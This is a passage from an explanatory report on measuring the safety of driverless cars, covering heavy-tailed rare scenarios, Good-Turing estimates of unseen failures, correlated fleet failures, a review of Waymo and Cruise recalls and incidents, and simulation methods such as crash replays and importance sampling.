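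In this pattern, called a heavy tail, very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up a substantial share of the risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary fleets that each drive a billion test miles. Both run into an unsafe surprise once per million miles, so each has about 1,000 surprises.

| | Short list of surprises | Long list of surprises |
|---|---|---|
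| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind seen | Almost unlimited | 1.01 million |

The two fleets start with the same average and do the same amount of testing and repair. One ends up with almost no surprises, while the other improves by 1%. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a developer who only drives, waits for failures and fixes them might never reach acceptable safety. The car would also have to recognize when it was facing something new and stay safe.

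There can be so many kinds of rare scenarios because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene give about a million combinations. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that the resulting problems differ in kind, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. The training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination.

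The argument has two uncertain premises. The first is that the tail is heavy. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the 2018 slide, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) still treats it as a possibility. Waymo's injury record doesn't suggest that strange situations dominate, since almost half of its injury crashes are ordinary front-to-rear collisions. But deaths are much rarer than injuries and may have different causes.

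The other premise is that each surprise needs its own fix, but a car that slows down whenever it is unsure would reduce p for thousands of kinds of surprise at once, including some that no engineer has thought of. Koopman recommends this kind of caution but warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so they may not slow down or ask a remote assistant for help. How much the heavy tail matters therefore depends on how well the software generalizes, which a count of past surprises does not measure.

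### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Even a single rare scenario can be difficult to train for. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is not the shape of the tail. Dangerous events are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables, so ordinary data contain very little information about danger.

Their argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's settings, and applies the average change. Suppose that only dangerous examples contain useful information about safety. The changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, but in any one batch they add random noise. If a fraction 10^(−r) of the examples are dangerous, Liu and Feng show that

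variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only the dangerous ones

If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6, and the noise has at least a million times the variance. Training on all the examples would take about a million times as much data to estimate the right change equally well. The proof assumes that dangerous and ordinary examples produce changes of similar size, which is most plausible early in training, so the exact factor is less reliable than the general conclusion.

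One remedy, training only on dangerous examples, requires someone to decide first which examples are dangerous. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), points out that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what a successful escape looks like. Standard methods for correcting unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. The problem grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

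Liu and Feng blame rarity for a "significant gap" in the safety of self-driving cars. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that a developer can overcome the problem well enough to beat average human drivers on the streets where it operates. Rarity is a more convincing reason to expect slower progress on the remaining rare failures. But Liu and Feng also note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, so better general reasoning might make up for some of the missing data.

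### Estimating how often new kinds appear

A developer can use its own records to estimate how much of the tail it has not yet seen. The method is Good-Turing estimation. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software bugs, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The estimate is

rate of new kinds per mile ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (miles driven)

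Suppose a kind of event occurs at a rate of λ per mile. The probability that it happens exactly once in n miles is λn × e^(−λn). The probability that it does not happen in n miles and then happens in the next one is about λ × e^(−λn), which is the first probability divided by n. Adding this up over all kinds of events gives the formula, without requiring the individual rates.

In an invented example, a fleet has driven 200 million miles and had 500 dangerous surprises, which engineers sort into 180 kinds. Of those kinds, 120 have occurred only once. The estimated rate of new kinds is 120 divided by 200 million miles, or 0.6 per million miles. The fleet's overall rate is 2.5 surprises per million miles, so about 24% of its next surprises should be of a new kind.

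Koopman's two fleets have the same average, but they would also get very different estimates. The fleet with the short list would probably have no kinds of surprise that appeared only once. The fleet with the long list would have about 990, so the formula would correctly estimate that 99% of its next surprises would be new.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a "kind". None of the injury crash types on Waymo's dashboard has exactly one crash, so the formula would give a rate of zero for new types. Someone who read the crash accounts and treated every unusual detail as a new kind could classify nearly every crash as unique, and the estimated rate of new kinds would be almost as high as the total crash rate.

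In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a more practical definition, in which a failure is new if no existing fix would have dealt with it. Their variant of Good-Turing estimation gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new failure. A developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough, without gaining the extra chances to pass by luck that come from extending an ordinary test. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not on cars.

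They also explain why the amount of testing alone cannot set such a limit. A heavy enough tail could leave almost all the failures unseen, however many tests are run. The developer has to look at the test results, especially how often the same failures recurred. For outsiders, a developer's log of failures, sorted by type, is therefore far more informative than the number of miles driven.

Good-Turing estimation has other limits. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the usual results cover only the total probability of everything unseen, so they don't show whether one scenario is missing or ten thousand. The formula also doesn't account for how much harm each new kind of scenario does. It assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which stops being true when a fleet moves to a snowy city. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear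 in the data too rarely for the system to handle them reliably, such as black ice recorded only once.

### When many cars fail together

The heavy tail concerns separate surprises that each affect one car, whereas a correlated failure makes many vehicles fail together because they run the same software or depend on the same outside service. The Poisson intervals around crash rates assume that crashes happen independently. If one fault causes four crashes, the interval counts them as four separate pieces of evidence instead of one.

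Statisticians call the result overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. Small clusters would make little difference to Waymo's main result. If its 183 injury crashes had come in independent groups of four, the variance would be four times as large and the interval twice as wide. The range for the reduction in injury crashes would widen from 79–85% to about 77–87%.

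Rare events that hit a whole city are a more serious problem. A fleet's experience of earthquakes, power cuts and cyberattacks has to be counted in events, because more cars and more miles do not produce more earthquakes. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power cut in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars in December 2025. This counts as experience of one power cut, even though it stalled hundreds of cars.

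If a fleet gets through one rare event, such as a major earthquake, without a death, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a death in the next one is 95%. After ten events without a death, the limit is 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. No city has 59 major earthquakes in the lifetime of a software version. Doubling the fleet halves the time needed to measure its ordinary crash rate but does not shorten the wait for 59 earthquakes.

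Remote assistance can also turn many separate difficulties into a shared one, because the cars rely on the same assistants. In another invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. On average, about eight assistants are busy. A company with 40 assistants would record only short waits until the day a power cut made every car ask at once, when the last car would wait 25 minutes. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

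A single failure that affects many vehicles at once can transform a fleet's average death rate for the year. A hypothetical fleet drives 10 billion miles a year, about fifty times Waymo's current pace, and ordinary crashes kill 20 people a year, or 0.2 per 100 million miles. At the 2013 human rate, the same mileage would produce 109 deaths. If a software fault then kills 100 people in one afternoon, the year's total rises to 120 deaths, or 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate.

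If such a disaster happened once every ten years on average, the long-run rate would be 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, still 72% below the human rate. The fleet would save many lives, but about nine years in ten would have no disaster, and the death rates from those years would understate the long-run risk by a third.

After five years without a disaster, the fleet would have driven 50 billion miles and had about 100 deaths. The usual Poisson interval would put its death rate between 0.16 and 0.24 per 100 million miles, which is accurate for independent crashes but leaves out disasters. By the rule of three, however, the fleet could still have a disaster rate as high as 0.6 a year. At that rate, disasters would add 60 deaths a year and raise the true death rate to 0.8 per 100 million miles, more than three times the top of the interval.

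A developer can reduce this risk by updating a small part of the fleet first, so that a fault affects fewer cars before anyone notices it. This doesn't help with an earthquake, or with a fault that has been in every car for years and needs an unusual trigger.

Human drivers also fail together, for example in a pileup in fog or on a morning of black ice. Their failures are less uniform because some drivers slow down or stay home. The human benchmark already includes many such days, but a new fleet's record may include none.

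### How much unseen harm the record leaves room for

If events happen independently, Waymo's argument from its low crash rates holds even with a heavy tail of rare scenarios, because the average includes every rare event that has occurred. If the number of crashes of each kind follows a Poisson distribution, so does the total, however many kinds there are. The exact interval for Waymo's serious crashes therefore allows for independent rare scenarios that its cars have not encountered, as long as the software and driving conditions stay the same.

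Unseen hazards would have to add 55 serious crashes to the 3 in Waymo's record, or one every 4.9 million miles, to cancel its advantage in such crashes. About 200 different scenarios would be enough if each came up once per billion miles and always caused a serious crash. But a fleet facing that many would already have had about 54 serious crashes from them. The upper end of the 95% interval is a long-run average of 8.8 serious crashes over the same mileage, which would allow for about 21 of these scenarios and still be an 85% reduction.

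A rare scenario weakens the comparison only if the cars handle it worse than people do. Koopman acknowledges that human drivers eventually meet situations they have never seen before, but says they usually manage by sensing that something is wrong and reducing the risk while they work out what to do. When they fail, the resulting deaths are part of the human benchmark. If a scenario that occurs once per billion miles always kills one person when a robotaxi meets it, but only half the time when a human driver does, the robotaxi's disadvantage is 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles, not 0.1.

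The calculation is less reassuring about future risk. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update, equipment change or new operating area can make past results a worse guide. An update can change p for many scenarios at once, and a new city changes f. The old interval doesn't describe the risk after such changes, although the large gap in serious crashes leaves some margin for them.

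Whether correlated failures would cancel Waymo's safety advantage depends on how many cars fail at once. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have about 2 serious crashes a year, and human drivers would have about 44 over the same distance, a difference of 42. With 4,000 cars, about the number Waymo recalled in 2026, a failure that happened once a year would have to cause a serious crash in roughly 1% of the fleet to cancel the advantage. A failure that happened once every ten years would have to do so in about 10% of the fleet, or 420 cars. These percentages stay the same as the fleet grows, provided each car drives as far as before.

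The margin for rare failures is much smaller for deaths, because chance could still explain why Waymo has had two fatal crashes instead of about six. Even if the rate of two per 271.3 million miles is accurate, the advantage is only about three fewer fatal crashes a year at the current pace. One failure per decade that caused fatal crashes in 30 of the 4,000 cars would cancel it.

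## Rare failures on record and how they were counted

Most known failures of driverless cars in rare situations hurt nobody, so they barely affect injury rates. They appear in recall filings, traffic citations and federal investigations. In a recall filing, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which the company may have installed before it files.

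### What a driverless car does when it is unsure

A driverless car deals with a confusing situation in stages. The software first has to detect a problem, such as an object it cannot classify with confidence or a road that does not match the map. The car then slows down or stops. If the software still cannot choose a course, it sends a remote assistant a request for an answer or a path. The car then drives on or, if the remote help fails, stays where it is until someone comes to move it.

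The first stage fails when the software makes an error with high confidence. If it classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts the car to slow down or contact anyone.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. It is safe on most city streets, but other traffic may run into a car that stops in a freeway lane, and a car that stops outside a firehouse blocks the fire engines. Pulling over avoids some of these problems but is dangerous if a person is lying under the car.

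Remote assistants may be slow or mistaken. At the California rate of 4.9 requests per thousand miles, Waymo's whole fleet would send about 20,000 requests a week. Even if they were right 99.9% of the time, the assistants would give about 20 wrong answers a week. A car that has correctly stopped may also set off again too soon, with or without advice.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

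Cruise explained the error in a recall filing for 950 cars that November. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. The new software instead kept the car where it was. Nobody found out whether this fix worked in driverless service, because California had suspended Cruise's permits and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

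In crash statistics, this is one crash with a serious injury. The dragging, which the software alone caused, adds nothing to the count if the first impact had already seriously injured her. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid fines over its reporting.

Cruise estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles. The fault would therefore have raised a fleet's serious-injury crash rate by 5% to 48% of the human rate, and a fleet that did well otherwise could still have had a lower rate than human drivers. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, and by its own estimate, the chance of such a crash over that distance was 5% to 39%.

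The sequence of events was very unusual and may well have been out-of-distribution, but a person trapped under a car after a collision is a foreseeable hazard. A rule to stay still after hitting a pedestrian would have covered that hazard, even if no engineer had imagined the other driver's role in the crash.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

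According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off.

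The first known case of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such cases, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the problem, but no car had hit anyone. In December, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles anyway.

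NHTSA had opened its investigation in October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), records that media reports prompted the investigation. There had been no crash, so crash reports could not have prompted it.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. The Robot Report says five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to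 fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When the company announced the software recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers.

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide road. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

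This failure had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The software stopped the car, kept it there and sent a suitable query to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's reliance on remote assistants.

The NTSB is also investigating a case from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

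On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

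The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17, while the following year had about four times as many school weeks. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and were spread over that whole year, the number per school week would have fallen by more than 60%, and the number per mile by even more, because the fleet was growing. The fix may have removed one cause and left others. That would be an improvement, but Waymo had said in December 2025 that its updates were enough.

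A stopped school bus is a known scenario. The software usually recognized the bus, and the original fault came from a conflict between a rule to stay stopped and a rule to keep out of the way.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, Fox News reports. Five months later, its cars began driving into roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

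Twelve of these 13 cases happened on just two days, which looks like correlated failure on a small scale.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided in June on a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began gradually returning to freeways on June 25, and every driverless car had the software by June 29.

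The fix failed before winter. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another car tried to overtake patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's freeway ban and Waymo's nationwide halt followed.

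On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, this time for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways for now, which prevents the problem without improving the software. It treated these cases as a new defect, although the danger to workers in the closed lanes was the same as in May.

None of these cases appears in Waymo's injury rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the November recall's closed-lane cases, and its filing on the spring cases mentions none. Even if someone had been injured, the comparison with human drivers would not have included the injury, because Waymo's dashboard covers only surface streets.

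The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If each of the 24 entries had an independent 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions. The clustering weakens the evidence further, because the outcomes for seven cars passing through one zone on one day are not independent.

Construction zones are common on American freeways, and Waymo knew about some of these closures in advance. Rolling roadblocks are more likely to be an out-of-distribution scenario, although highway police use them routinely.

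### Police hand signals

The other recall Waymo filed on November 19 covers the same 4,488 vehicles. A Waymo at an intersection had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. According to Rivers, the defect was that cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. The software therefore seems to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight, whereas a human driver would normally remember it.

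The collision may appear in the federal crash reports, depending on the damage. It would count in the injury rate only if someone was hurt, and the news reports mention no injury. The fix is too recent to judge.

*Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are Now Capable Of Reacting To Police Hand Signals* (Datta, 2019) describes a company video of a car following an officer's signals at an intersection where the traffic lights had failed. Years later, a San Francisco police official told the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research group, that Waymo's cars had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control." In one case, a Waymo stopped for a motorcycle officer, then drove around the officer into a lane reserved for a motorcade. The video showed that a car could obey an officer, but not how reliably the fleet would do so when the view was poor or the instruction unusual.

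### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat dark intersections as four-way stops. Waymo explained in a post three days later, reproduced in part by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that a car may still ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to the company, but so many requested confirmation at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

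Some of the stalled robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. If one car is stuck behind another, answering the rear car's request first doesn't help, because it still can't move. The assistants may need to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately.

In response, Waymo gave the software information about power cuts, so that cars would need less confirmation before proceeding, and revised its emergency plans. Only another large power cut can properly test these changes.

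A stalled car rarely hits anything, so the event barely affected the crash statistics. Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its own vehicle, so if a blocked ambulance had reached a patient too late, that harm would not have been counted either. Dark traffic lights were familiar, and the cars mostly handled them well, but hundreds of lights going dark at once was new, and testing one car at one intersection would not have revealed the problem.

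### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the girl got out of a car in a line of traffic, moved toward the front of the car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. She had minor injuries and walked to the curb. A remote assistant called 911.

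The Waymo had been going 17 mph. The company says the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, based on its model (Insurance Journal, 2026). An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the car braked well if the model is right.

NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been going more slowly to begin with. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution."

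Waymo's own figures suggest that a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 253 (289 − 36), and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car starting at just under 16 mph and braking equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. The modeled human, who braked later, would have had to start at less than 10 mph to stop in time. This estimate is rough because it treats the child's position as fixed, but it shows that braking better than the modeled human does not establish that the car's speed was right.

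This crash should be one of the 58 injury crashes on Waymo's dashboard for Los Angeles, where it counts the same as a passenger's sore neck after a rear-end collision. It is not among the three serious crashes because the injury was minor. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

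A child running out from between cars is a known scenario for any large fleet. Waymo has not issued a recall over the crash, and the federal investigations were still open in November.

### Floodwater, gates and a towed truck

*Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a compilation of federal data, lists six Waymo recalls from 2024 to 2026. The two in November bring the total to eight.

The flood recall of May 2026 followed a single event that April, when an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The software had detected the water, so recognition was not the main problem. Waymo decided on the recall four days after the event, before anyone had been hurt. In May, Waymo's driving restrictions were the only remedy on file, and NHTSA asked the company to describe a permanent one. San Antonio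 is not among the five areas the dashboard covers, so even an injury there would not have affected the published rate.

The three earlier recalls all followed collisions with objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. No one was injured. Waymo had corrected the software in November 2024, months before it filed the recall. Another recall, in June 2024, followed a low-speed collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had underestimated how much damage hitting the pole would do. Gates and poles are ordinary objects, so these collisions too were known scenarios.

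The oldest and best example of an out-of-distribution scenario is from December 2023, when a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backward and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo hit the pickup because its software expected the pickup to move in the direction its wheels and body suggested. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo corrected the prediction in a software release dated December 20, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers the 444 vehicles with the older software. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but the second Waymo was almost certain to repeat the first one's error because it ran the same software.

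### Harmless noise or early warning

| Case | In an injury rate? | Kind of scenario | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Yes, as one serious crash | Unusual sequence, foreseeable hazard | Not tested in driverless service |
| Santa Monica child, 2026 | Yes, as one minor injury | Known | No recall; investigations open |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Only if the collision hurt someone | Known, with an obstructed view | Too early to judge |
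| Towed pickup, 2023 | No | Out-of-distribution | No later recall for the same fault |
| Utility pole, 2024 | No | Known | No later recall for the same fault |
| Chains and gates, to 2024 | No | Known | No later recall for the same fault |
| School buses, from 2025 | No | Known | Violations continued |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | No | Known singly, new at that scale | Needs another large power cut |
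| Flooded road, 2026 | No | Known | Temporary limits when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | No | Known | No, similar cases by October |
| Closed freeway lanes, fall 2026 | No | Mostly known | No permanent fix yet |

These cases can be read as harmless noise in a good record. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five did so beside the Waymo in Austin. If one of Waymo's illegal passes had injured a child, its count of injury crashes with pedestrians would have risen from 7 to 8, and its reduction in such crashes would have fallen from about 93% to 91%. The lapses on record are far from enough to cancel Waymo's overall advantage.

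But if an injured child would barely change the average, a good average is weak evidence that the cars are safe around school buses. Peña's figure was true and relevant to the risk for pedestrians in general, but it couldn't show whether the software would stay stopped for the next school bus.

The school bus and closed lane cases give good support to the opposite reading, that the lapses are warnings that show up too late in injury counts. In both cases, early lapses without injuries were followed by more of the same kind, even after Waymo had installed a fix, and the injury rate alone would not have revealed the problem at any point.

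The delay could be long. Suppose one illegal pass in a thousand injures a child. The 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta would then have had a 2.5% chance of causing an injury, and it would take about 700 passes before an injury became more likely than not. Waymo's engineers found the fault within weeks because they were tracking the passes directly.

The record does not show that such lapses usually lead to serious harm. None of the eight Waymo recalls followed a reported serious injury, and the company's injury crash rate did not rise while these problems were occurring. Before the severe injury in the Cruise case, no series of harmless cases of the same error had been publicized, so watching for small lapses might not have prevented it.

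Most of these cases were known scenarios that the cars handled badly, which seems to be evidence against the idea that the main danger is scenarios no one could imagine. Some of that pattern may reflect which failures get noticed. The school bus in Austin had cameras that record every vehicle passing its stop arm, and police and road crews notice a robotaxi where it shouldn't be. If a car makes a strange mistake on an empty street, only the company may know. Even for school buses, outsiders don't know how many times Waymo's cars stopped and waited correctly, so they cannot calculate a failure rate from the 25 violations or compare it with that of human drivers.

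## Evidence about rare scenarios from simulation and near misses

A fleet may drive for years before it encounters a particular rare danger, but a developer can simulate that danger thousands of times a day. Researchers can also study near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Simulation relies on a model of traffic and sensors, and near-miss research relies on a model of how near misses relate to crashes. These models also limit each method's ability to reveal scenarios nobody has thought of.

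### Replaying fatal crashes

One method takes a crash that killed someone and puts the automated system in place of one of the drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, did this for Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo already ran a driverless service. The researchers, all from Waymo, worked in five steps:

1. They asked for the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable material on 91.
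2. An outside engineering firm, which did not know that Waymo would run the simulations, reconstructed each vehicle's speed and path from police reports, photographs and other evidence.
3. The researchers labeled whoever made the first surprising move the initiator and the other party the responder. These labels do not indicate legal fault.
4. They replaced one human driver with Waymo's software and started the simulation well before the other party came within sensor range. They timed the start so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, a car that kept to the speed limit might reach the spot a few seconds later and miss the crash by luck.
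5. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result. The other party never tried to avoid the collision.

The researchers replaced only drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders.

When the software took the place of the driver who initiated the conflict, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it took the place of the driver who responded to it, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%), made four less severe and left three unchanged. In those three, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

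The 100% result shows only that the software does not repeat the errors of the human initiators, who had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted off the road. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes by driving normally. The test cannot show which errors the software would make that people don't, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in different ways.

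The 82% result is more informative because the software had to cope with someone else's mistake. But it comes from only 39 cases, and if they were a random sample of such situations, the true share could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%. The researchers also simulated essentially one version of each crash, although police evidence leaves speeds and positions uncertain. They say small changes could turn some of the avoided intersection crashes into collisions, or vice versa. The simulations mostly left out surrounding traffic, which could block the car's view or its escape route.

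A replay can show that the software reacts badly to a known scenario, but it cannot reveal new ones, because every case has already happened to a human driver.

### An attentive driver as the comparison

Police reported that many of the people in those crashes were impaired, which makes them an easy standard to beat. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore compared Waymo's software with NIEON, the company's model of a sober, attentive driver.

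The modeled driver's response time depends on how quickly a situation becomes surprising. Suppose an oncoming car is waiting to turn left. An attentive driver expects it to keep waiting, and when it starts to move, the driver needs a moment to give up that expectation and act. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete, then use a statistical model fitted to recordings of real drivers to estimate the response time from that interval. The modeled driver then brakes hard, at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

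The comparison left out the three rear-end crashes because a driver can do little about those. In 20 of the other 36 responder cases, Waymo's software avoided the crash without an emergency maneuver. In the remaining 16, the software avoided 12 collisions and the modeled human avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the modeled human.

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. It is more telling that the software did better in all six cases where the modeled driver crashed, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of them, the driver had not begun to react before impact.

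The comparison covers only the emergency. The modeled driver takes over at the speed and position set by Waymo's software, so the comparison doesn't test whether an attentive person would have slowed down earlier. In one case, the modeled driver had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver in the original crash. The real driver had been going just below the speed limit, while the modeled driver took over from a Waymo traveling at the limit.

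The same problem affects the claim in Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at a higher speed than its car did. If the modeled human also started at the Waymo's 17 mph, the comparison cannot show whether the car should have been going more slowly, which is NHTSA's question.

Much of the research on this standard comes from Waymo. Four Waymo researchers helped write *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a paper on a newer model of how people avoid collisions.

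### Importance sampling

Replays do not produce a crash rate. Simulating ordinary traffic, with each danger as frequent as it is in reality, can produce one, but almost every simulated mile is uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the tests and reduces the weight of each crash to compensate.

Let x stand for everything that other road users do during a test. P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimate is

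crash rate per test ≈ (1/n) × sum over all tests that end in a crash of P(x) / q(x)

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes this as tilting the probabilities toward danger. The ratio P/q, called the likelihood ratio, corrects for the tilt.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per million miles, and the automated car crashes in 1% of these encounters, or once per 100 million miles. Measuring that crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or 9.6 billion miles of ordinary simulation, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used.

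Now suppose the tester makes the cut-in happen once every 100 miles. It is 10,000 times as frequent as in reality, so each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. The car crashes once every 10,000 miles, and 96 crashes take only 960,000 miles. The estimated rate is

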